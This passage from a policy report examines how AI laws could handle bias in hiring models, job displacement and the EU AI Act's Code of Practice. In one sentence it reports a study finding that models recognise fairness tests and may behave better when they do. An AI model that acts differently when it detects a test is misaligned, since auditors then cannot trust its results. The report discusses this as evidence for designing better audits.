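Tests that change only a name avoid most of these problems. The two applicants are otherwise identical on paper, so a consistent gap must come from the name, whatever the local applicants are like. The perfect screener would pass such a test in both towns. A developer can therefore look for unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants, but it cannot measure the disparate impact of a tool that an employer will later use. A name test would also miss a model that unfairly marks down career breaks, because both versions of the résumé contain the break.

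### Dangerous capabilities depend on context too

Dangerous capabilities, like bias, depend on how people use a model, so that dependence may not be a good reason for legislators to leave bias out of frontier laws. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a frontier system can do varies with its prompt, its tools and the other software around it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access".

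Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report published with the models, covers one set of model weights released in two forms. Fable is for the public, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, is for vetted users. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It called a test of online influence campaigns inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. An employer's applicants are similarly hard to simulate.

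The main difference is what each test has to establish. A test for weapons help has to establish whether any plausible user could get it, so the tester can remove the safeguards, add good tools and look for the worst case. One success matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. Discrimination is usually a pattern across many ordinary decisions, and testing a model in one setting can't show how it behaves in all the others. People also agree that a model should not help make nerve gas, but they can agree on every fact about the perfect screener and still disagree about whether it is fair.

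The difference is much smaller when a test finds nothing. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that an absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to a bias audit that finds no bias.

Some biases also affect almost every use of a model. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025) gives the example of speech recognition, which makes more errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it to produce transcripts, those errors can enter the official record. The developer could have measured the error rates without knowing that a court would be a customer, so it is wrong to argue that this kind of bias can be tested only in use.

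### What a duty on developers could contain

Some developers already publish bias results. Anthropic tests its models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. In one question, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old are at a book club, and the model must say who was forgetful. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Mythos 5.1 got 100% of such questions right. When the question did contain the answer, its accuracy was 89.9%, and its errors leaned slightly away from stereotypes. Anthropic also reports a test of political bias.

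These results are reassuring about crude stereotyping but provide little evidence about hiring. Models score 100% on the test, so it cannot measure further improvement, and Anthropic ran it without a system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model in its product. Such instructions can greatly affect how a model responds. In extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, the same system card rates 60% of Fable 5.1's responses as appropriate without a system prompt and 94% with the one Anthropic uses on its own website.

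A legislature could require more useful tests in SB 53's transparency report. Name tests in hiring, lending and medicine would be a reasonable start. The audits suggest how to run them:

- use several names for each group, since a single name may have associations of its own;
- ask for ratings, decisions and rankings, with and without realistic details about the employer;
- repeat identical prompts to see how often the answer changes by chance;
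- plant a known bias in some of the data to check that the test would detect it.

The law could also require developers to tell vendors which uses they tested and what made the results worse. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's position about as much as any demographic effect they measured, or more. A vendor who knew this could shuffle the order in which candidates are listed.

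Cooperation with outside auditors would matter because models change. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white names, but Gao and colleagues found that a 2024 model from the company slightly favoured Black names and a 2026 model showed no clear gap. A vendor's audit can therefore become outdated when a developer replaces the model. The law could require developers to keep audited versions available for a time and to announce changes. Raman and colleagues also propose that developers disclose whom they supply with models, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects.

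The most demanding duty would be to correct known defects. Karvonen and Marks showed that this can be done by finding the patterns in a model's internal calculations that correspond to race and gender, and shifting them to a neutral midpoint while the model runs. This reduced every gap to below 2.5 points, and usually below one. The loss in general ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, ranged from under 0.5% to 3.7%, depending on the model. A vendor that rents a model over the internet cannot make this change because it has no access to the model's internal calculations.

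Raman and colleagues argue that researchers know too little about how training choices affect fairness later, so the law should require companies to gather and disclose information rather than prescribe outcomes. A narrower rule might meet much of this objection by requiring a correction only when a name test shows a gap in several formats that is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Such a rule would also be easier to defend in court than Colorado's 2024 act, because it would require only that a model treat identical applicants alike. It would apply equally to models that favour Black candidates or women. A developer could still argue, as xAI did, that the rule violated its freedom of speech.

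### Would the duty help?

The best argument for a duty on developers is that a single defect can reach every company that builds on the model. Small gaps between groups are also hard for those companies to detect. A retailer that selects about half its applicants would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to reliably detect a two-percentage-point gap in selection rates. A developer can run tens of thousands of matched pairs before release and share the results with every customer.

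Deployers can sometimes fix the problem themselves by removing information. When Young and Matthews removed each patient's name, age and gender in the triage audit, the share of pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate expected from repeating the same prompt. But doctors need to know a patient's age, and when the researchers put it back, some of DeepSeek-V3.1's bias against women remained. Removing names from résumés may not be enough either, because Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to a candidate's link to a historically Black college.

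The main danger is false assurance. An employer might point to the developer's clean report and skip its own audit, even though its prompt, job and applicants differ from those the developer tested. Vohra and Ravikiran found that when models were shown an obvious bias test again and asked what it had been for, they identified it as a fairness test 89% of the time. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so developers would need to disguise their tests.

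Responsibility could also become harder to assign. If a hiring tool discriminated, the developer could blame the vendor's prompt and the vendor could blame the model. According to Gao and colleagues, a judge ruled in June 2026 that Workday must face class claims on behalf of Black applicants and women as well as older workers. But Workday is a vendor, so the case does not settle what the developer of an underlying model would owe a rejected applicant. A statute could reduce the confusion by making the developer responsible for running the tests and reporting them honestly, and by stating that a good report is no defence for an employer whose own results are discriminatory.

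A testing duty in a frontier law would still not cover many of the relevant models. The four models in the mortgage audit, including the one with the 20-point gap, fall far below SB 53's computing threshold, and much hiring software uses no language model. To cover these systems, a legislature would have to put the duty in an automated-decision law and apply it to anyone who supplies a model for consequential decisions, whatever the model's size.

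## What could an AI law do about job displacement?

By late 2026, the clearest sign of AI's effect on American jobs was that young people were having trouble getting hired for office work. There was much less evidence that AI was displacing people who already had jobs. Most laws and bills on AI and employment apply only when an employer lays people off, so they don't cover people who have trouble getting hired.

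### What the employment data show

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US (a workforce nonprofit unrelated to New York's RAISE Act), estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The estimate compares the actual 31.9 million jobs with the about 33.4 million there would have been if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

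The fall since 2023 accounts for less than half of the 1.5 million. The rest is growth that the estimate assumes would have happened if the old trend had continued. The researchers concluded that employers had stopped hiring people rather than laid them off. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a payroll company, to study hiring at a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group therefore ended 19%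 below the level it would have reached had it grown as fast as the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall in July 2025.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers in exposed occupations came from reduced hiring, since they were not leaving or losing their jobs more often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In their main comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment growth differed by about 18 percentage points. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees cut the gap to 9 points, perhaps because graduates were struggling for other reasons or because AI mostly affects graduate work. But the declines were concentrated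 in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

Other studies found little effect on employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes research with the Budget Lab at Yale that found the mix of occupations across the whole labour market stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which also found no economy-wide job loss. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total.

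In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations that used AI most. The payroll study found nearly the reverse, that employers adjusted the number of young workers rather than their base pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, a law that counts lost jobs will miss most of the harm.

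### Why it is hard to attribute a lost job to AI

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks and 15% of them leave each year. The insurer buys an AI system and stops replacing those who leave. After three years it has about 61 clerks, without having dismissed anyone. Its managers may have stopped hiring because of the AI system, because they expected fewer claims, or because borrowing had become expensive. They may not know how much each reason mattered.

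Even when an employer lays people off, "because of AI" can mean several things. *SB 951* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI layoffs, gives examples. When Jack Dorsey cut 40% of the staff at his payments company, Block, he said that AI tools and smaller teams had changed how companies work. Oracle laid off about 30,000 people to help pay for AI infrastructure, so AI contributed to the cuts even if no software took over the workers' jobs. A company that doesn't use AI can also lay people off after losing customers to a rival that does.

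Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable. The committee cites a Resume.org survey of 1,000 American hiring managers, in which 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". On a government form, employers may instead have an incentive to play down AI, since naming it could attract regulators and bad publicity.

Employers blame AI for job cuts far more often in public announcements than in official filings. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, counted 142,393 that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts it recorded, as Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. It counted 54,694 in the same months of 2025. New York asks employers about automation when they file layoff notices, and in the first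 year none of them blamed it.

Jobs that were never created are even harder to attribute. The insurer might have created 20 new posts without AI, but nobody can say which graduates would have got them. Researchers can estimate the total by comparing occupations exposed to AI with others, as the payroll study did. That estimate can help a government decide how much to spend on young workers, but not which individuals to compensate.

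### Does job displacement belong in a safety law?

A model that displaces workers is usually doing what its customer paid for, and the jobs are not lost in a single incident, so the developer would have little to correct or report under a safety law. A developer could protect bookkeepers by making its model bad at bookkeeping, but this would also hurt small shops that cannot afford a bookkeeper.

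The gains may also be large. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey study, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But more than 70% of the decline in employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growth is in the highest-paid two-fifths. A displaced shop assistant does not benefit much from a new vacancy for a nurse. This is a good reason to tax some of the gains and help the people who lose out, but that is a different task from preventing an accident.

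The main grounds for treating displacement as a safety problem are its speed and scale. An economy that can absorb a million displaced workers over ten years may not be able to absorb them in one. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who co-founded RAISE US, spoke of a level of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy" (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Senator Josh Hawley has cited projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. Unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, and 20% would approach the level in the worst years of the Great Depression.

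Developers may also foresee the change before anyone else. They know what a model can do before they release it, and afterwards they can see which tasks people give it. Both the payroll study and the Apollo study relied on the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies use of Anthropic's Claude models by task. Anthropic publishes this index voluntarily and could stop.

But a developer does not know whether a customer will use AI to serve more people or to hire fewer, and it cannot observe its competitors' customers. The fall in hiring, for example, showed up in ADP's payroll records, not a developer's. The developer's knowledge is a good reason to require it to share information, but a weak reason to hold it responsible for the unemployment rate.

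The table sets out six instruments that legislators could use and the kind of law that suits each.

| Instrument | Who must act | Trigger | What it would change | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff and hiring reports | Employers | Jobs cut or left unfilled because of AI | Government and researchers get better data | Labour law |
| Advance notice and consultation | Employers | A planned mass layoff | Workers get time to prepare or negotiate | Labour law |
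| Forecasts and usage data | Developers | A new model, or a yearly deadline | Governments get earlier warning | Frontier safety law |
| Levies | AI companies or their customers | Revenue, use or computing power | Government raises money, and automation may slow | Tax law |
| Wage insurance and retraining | Government, sometimes employers | A worker's loss of a job | Workers recover some income or gain skills | Labour law, or tax law for training incentives |
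| Limits on deployment | Employers or developers | Use of AI in a protected job, or release of a model | Displacement slows or stops | Labour law and union contracts |

### Reports of AI-related job losses

New York was the first real test of reporting. Under a change Governor Kathy Hochul ordered in January 2025, employers filing mass-layoff notices must now say whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. If it did, they tick a box and name the technology, according to National Law Review. By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and none had ticked the box (HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026)).

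National Law Review concluded that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or businesses were not reporting it. Both may be true, and New York's thresholds also exclude many layoffs. According to SHRM's *NY proposes AI layoff disclosure rule under WARN Act*, an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file if it plans to lay off 250 of them, or 25 if they make up a third of a site's workforce. An insurer that lets its clerks leave without replacing them would not have to file. A year in which no employer ticked the form's AI box is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect on jobs.

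Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a broader federal bill in November 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The department would decide which private companies to include. Each employer would report:

- how many people it laid off substantially because AI had taken over their work;
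- how many it hired because of AI;
- how many recently occupied posts it decided not to fill because of AI;
- how many people it was retraining because of AI.

The department would publish the results and, twice a year, analyse the net effect. This is much better than a tick-box. The insurer would have to report the clerks' jobs it chose not to refill if AI was a substantial reason. But a job counts only if someone held it during the previous quarter, so the insurer would not report the 20 new jobs it never created. A new company that used AI from the start and hired few people would also have nothing to report.

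The bill does not define "substantially due to", and it sets no penalty for failing to report. Representatives from both parties introduced a House version in June 2026 (U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026)). One of them, Sara Jacobs, said the country did not yet know "when, how or to what extent" AI would change the workforce, and that Congress needed the data to legislate.

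In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees, including those not laying anyone off, to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August, its sponsors and labour leaders were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

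These duties belong in labour law because employers make hiring decisions, whichever model they use. A frontier safety law would cover only AI developers' own staff. Regular surveys of all employers would probably work better than layoff forms, particularly if the government kept individual answers confidential. Companies would then have less reason to hide or exaggerate AI's role.

### Advance notice and consultation

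California went further than New York in September 2026, but not nearly as far as its unions wanted. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 951, by Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes. An early version described by Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. By July the bill required 60 days' notice before a layoff of 50 workers. It also gave displaced workers at larger employers the right to bid first on other jobs there.

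The July version would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI, and to name the company that developed or sold the system. The duty would have applied only if AI was the only cause, so an employer with any other reason could have avoided it.

The legislature removed the hiring notice and the right of first bid before it passed the bill. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds information to the notices California already required for mass layoffs. If AI or other automation was a substantial cause, the employer must state how many jobs the technology replaced, which functions it will perform and what type of system it is. The notice no longer has to name the developer, so the state will not be able to connect layoffs with particular frontier models.

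The state's Employment Development Department must send the legislature a report on hiring by January 2028. The report may recommend a public notice when employers stop hiring because of AI, but the department can satisfy the law by summarising existing research.

SB 951 does not give workers more time to prepare. It leaves the 60-day notice period, the coverage thresholds and the penalties unchanged, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out. Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027, but the bill's text does not set that date, and California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January.

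The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, had objected that the July bill put duties on AI layoffs that did not apply to economic layoffs of the same size. This objection is fair for the right of first bid, because a clerk who loses her job in a recession needs another one just as much as a clerk replaced by software. But it could equally support giving the right to all laid-off workers. The objection has less force against the disclosure requirement that survived, because the state cannot learn how AI affects layoffs without asking about AI.

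Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, welcomed SB 951 and three other workplace bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. She said the unions want human control over the technology, limits on surveillance and workers to come first. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) dates the signing to 30 September, almost a year after Newsom vetoed SB 7, the earlier bill on software that manages workers.

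Consultation would give workers more influence than notice does. A 1998 EU directive requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce them, with the aim of reaching an agreement, though employers can go ahead without one. Consultation could produce a plan to retrain workers if it begins while the company is choosing its software, but it will mostly be about severance pay if it begins 60 days before they leave.

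### Forecasts and usage data from developers

Forecasting is the tool that best suits a frontier safety law. Anthropic has already published three scenarios for the American job market, each with a different level of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes these scenarios. The possible losses include a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years.

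Such forecasts are highly uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Payroll data to June 2026 show no general job loss, but his forecast extends to 2030, so it is too early to say he was wrong. Developers also have mixed motives, since predicting that AI will replace millions of workers both warns the public and promotes their product to investors.

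A legislature would learn more by requiring the information behind the forecast. Developers could publish, at least once a year, how much people use their models for the tasks of each occupation and how often the model does the whole task. The second figure matters because the payroll study found that, among workers aged 22 to 25, occupations with more of this automating use had significantly weaker employment growth. Overall use was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for automation. Before releasing a new model, developers could also report how well it performs job tasks.

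SB 53 already requires a transparency report with each new model, so California could add these items without creating a new system. The report could help a state decide which training courses to expand, or warn students two years before a hiring freeze shows up in payroll records, though it would not save anyone's job. But large AI companies should have to share the data even if they don't train frontier models, because a cheap older model may be good enough to answer customer service calls.

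### Levies on AI companies or computing power

A law could tax AI companies' revenue, the computing power they use or each token (a fragment of text) their models produce. In the same Axios interview, Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government. Anthropic's October 2025 list of economic policy ideas included taxes on computing and tokens, though the company presented them as subjects for research and did not endorse them.

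Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a broader tax in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and every adult citizen would receive a share of the fund. The two companies have publicly committed to less so far. Boak reports that Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are partners of RAISE US, which has over $500 million for education and training and is exploring changes to corporate taxes that would keep people in work.

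A small levy would not replace much lost income. Edlich and Slok estimate that AI is already costing 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year in pay. To raise that amount, a 3% levy would have to apply to more than $900 billion of revenue, far more than AI developers currently earn from their models.

Many economists oppose taxing automation itself. Suppose a task costs $100 when a worker does it and $80 when AI does it. With a $25 tax on the AI, the employer would keep the worker, but society would spend $100 on something it could have had for $80. It would be better off automating the task, taxing profits generally and giving the worker some of the $20 saved. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar case in 2017 against Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. He asked why a government would single out robots when airline check-in kiosks and word processors had also replaced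 workers.

The example changes if the tax system favours machines. Suppose the worker's labour costs $75 and payroll and income taxes add $25, while the AI costs $80 and is barely taxed. The employer saves $20 by automating, even though the worker would have used fewer resources. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2020 that the American tax code encourages excessive automation in this way, because it taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software. Cutting taxes on work would address the problem without requiring officials to decide which software counts as AI.

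Economists also disagree about whether displaced workers can change occupation. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a robot tax can be worthwhile as long as workers who cannot do so are still in the labour force. In their model, the best tax falls to zero once those workers retire. The argument for a temporary levy therefore depends partly on how well retraining works.

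A levy belongs in tax law, where legislators can weigh it against other taxes and decide who should get the money. Computing power is a particularly poor basis for it, because a laboratory designing medicines may use far more than a company replacing its call centre staff with AI. Alex Bores's "AI dividend", which would tax large AI companies, avoids that problem but would still need a way to separate their AI income from their other income.

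### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference when they take a job that pays less than their old one. If a clerk who earned $48,000 finds a job at $36,000, insurance covering half the loss would pay her $6,000 a year. The United States offered this to some workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paying up to $10,000 over two years. The programme stopped accepting new groups in 2022. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years.

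The trade programme required the Department of Labor to confirm that trade had contributed to the layoffs. An AI version would face the same attribution problem as the layoff reports, and payments would depend on the answer. The simplest solution is to insure everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. This would cost more, but the clerk would not have to argue about whether software or a recession had displaced her. It still would not help a graduate who had never been hired and so had no previous wage to insure.

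Retraining could help the graduate too, but it is a large task. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could move to a growing occupation with little or no retraining. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. RAISE US's $500 million is about $45 for each of the 11 million workers, so it can pay for experiments but not a national programme.

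Warner has proposed a tax incentive for employers that train workers for recognised qualifications (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The incentive might help the insurer retrain its clerks as fraud investigators. It would do less for people whose employers no longer need them, because a company has little reason to train someone for a job elsewhere.

Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. This would help young people more than wage insurance or layoff notices, because it would give them a first job.

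Newsom has called for ideas such as wage replacement and "universal basic capital", which would give people a stake in the economy's wealth. His executive order of May 2026 mostly commissions studies, including reviews of severance pay, training and unemployment insurance. None of these programmes requires a frontier developer to do anything, so including them in a frontier safety law would not help them, except perhaps by winning the votes of legislators who wanted both.

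### Limits on deployment

The most forceful option is to prevent companies from using AI to replace people. A frontier regulator could block a model that seemed likely to eliminate too many jobs, but doing so would also prevent its use in medicine, teaching and everything else. Customers might buy a competitor's model instead. The regulator would also need a threshold for blocking a model, and nobody knows what score on a test of office work corresponds to a million lost jobs.

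Limits on particular jobs are more precise. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but Newsom vetoed both. Supporters also defended those bills on safety grounds, an argument that is easier to make about a 40-ton truck than about an AI system that handles insurance claims. A permanent requirement to employ someone whose work is no longer needed raises prices for everyone else, so a temporary limit that gives workers time to retrain or retire is easier to defend.

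Unions can negotiate limits on AI without a new statute. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, AI output does not count as literary material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to. A contract like this can be tailored to one industry and renegotiated when it expires, but it does not cover the large majority of American private-sector workers, who have no union. Newsom's order gave California's labour agency until 15 October 2026 to review how collective bargaining was dealing with AI.

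## What happens when one law covers all of these harms?

Most of the American laws described so far deal with one harm each. The best available test of a broader law is the history of the European Union's AI Act, which covers both biased hiring software and catastrophic risks from frontier models but does very little about job losses.

So far the Act has worked much like several separate laws. Its rules for frontier models have applied since August 2025, but its main rules on biased software will not apply until December 2027. When experts wrote the detailed guidance for frontier developers, they also removed discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess.

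### The layers of the AI Act

Suppose that the retailer with the applicant-ranking tool is in France. The Act has three layers that might apply to the tool.

The Act has banned a few uses of AI since February 2025, and several of the bans concern discrimination. A company may not use people's faces or other biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. An employer may not use software to read its workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance extends this ban to job applicants. Ordinary software for ranking applicants breaks none of these rules, even if it favours men.

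*High-risk uses.* The ranking tool belongs in this layer, which covers listed uses in areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits and policing. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, which must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also check the tool's training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or correct them. The Act lets the vendor use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, under strict conditions if it needs that data to find and correct a bias.

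The retailer must follow the vendor's instructions, have a competent person oversee the tool and tell applicants that the retailer is using it. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. These rights resemble those in Colorado's current law, but the vendor's duty to look for bias and correct it is closer to what Colorado repealed. Unlike the American four-fifths guideline, the Act sets no passing score.

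Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. A bank would therefore have to consider which groups its loan software might harm, but the retailer would not have to do the same for its hiring tool.

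If the vendor built the tool on another company's language model, that company also has duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act does not list the systemic risks, so it was unclear whether a developer had to assess the risk of discrimination.

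None of the layers does much about job losses. Software that helps an employer choose whom to dismiss counts as high-risk, so its vendor must check it for bias. But an employer that closes a department because a chatbot can do the work has no duty under the Act to justify the decision or soften its effects. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but this is a much weaker duty than consulting them about redundancies. The Act leaves redundancy consultation to the EU's 1998 directive and national labour law, and it lets member states give workers more protection.

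### How discrimination left the Code's mandatory list

The Act describes the duties of frontier developers in a few paragraphs, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice that explains how to meet those duties. A developer can sign the Code or show in some other way that it complies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, was one of the chairs.

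The drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing to an experiment on the effect of scope within one broad law. Between November 2024 and July 2025, the drafters changed the list of risks that companies had to assess, while the Act and the few companies they were writing for stayed the same. The experiment is imperfect because the politics around the Code also changed. The draft dates in the table come from Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the date of the final version comes from Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025).

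| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | On the mandatory list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight (now including automated AI research); manipulation; discrimination | On the mandatory list, with a fuller definition |
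| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; manipulation | On a list for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code, 10 July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The first draft's category was "large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies", according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought this too narrow. CDT (2024) wanted to delete "large-scale" because developers might otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal" because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a comment from a company that hosts AI models, warned that under the draft's categories, risks with better evidence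 might get too few resources, or might get tests that ignored how people use a model.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave two examples of what its discrimination category meant: widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and use of a model as the basis for many products that then inherit its bias. The category excluded intentional misuse. As with the other risks, a developer would have had to define the level it considered unacceptable, justify that choice and report its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

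That would have been a serious duty, requiring a developer to decide, for example, how large a gap between applicants with Black and white names should stop it from releasing a model. The drafters had chosen risks partly based on whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess them, even if it could not always reduce them. So in December 2024 they evidently thought developers could assess bias, despite the limits of testing a model before anyone builds it into a product.

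Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the mandatory list to an appendix, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and harm to the environment. Developers had to assess one of these risks only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters described the risks they had removed as serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the Act's rules on AI systems, which include the high-risk layer, and three EU laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.

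### The objections

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act objected within two weeks, in a letter to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. Meyer (2025) published the letter in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The signatories included members of the centre-right, liberal, green and socialist groups in the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention" and that narrowing the Act through a code was "dangerous, undemocratic".

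Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, also suspected American pressure. A month before the third draft appeared, US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris. Benifei told Meyer that it would be naive to think weaker rules could satisfy the Trump administration. The timing fits, but neither his comments nor the letter contained direct evidence that American pressure changed the list.

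CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) tested the drafters' claim that other laws would deal with discrimination, and found gaps in each of them:

- A product built on a frontier model may fall outside the high-risk layer altogether.
- Most private companies do not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment.
- A vendor must reduce only those risks that it can reasonably address by designing its own system or providing technical information, which may exclude bias that comes from the underlying model.
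- The platform law requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the digital markets law does not require them at all.

The point about bias in the underlying model is the most important, but CDT overstates it. A vendor can often reduce inherited bias through its own design choices, such as removing names from CVs or choosing a different model. CDT is right about bias that only the model's developer can correct. The draft made the vendor's job even harder because it required developers to record how they had looked for bias in their training data but did not require them to share that record with the companies that built on their models.

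The change also weakened outside checks. Independent assessors had to examine only the risks that the developer had identified, so they would not report on discrimination if the developer had left it out.

Another letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from 16 organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society. They were responding to a further argument for the shorter list, which was that the Code would be easiest to follow if it resembled the safety frameworks many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias. They had a point, because a law that copies what companies already do will also omit whatever they chose to leave out.

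### What the drafters changed in reply

Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs and a former member of the European Parliament, told Meyer that the drafters looked forward to working with everyone on the final version. They made only a small concession.

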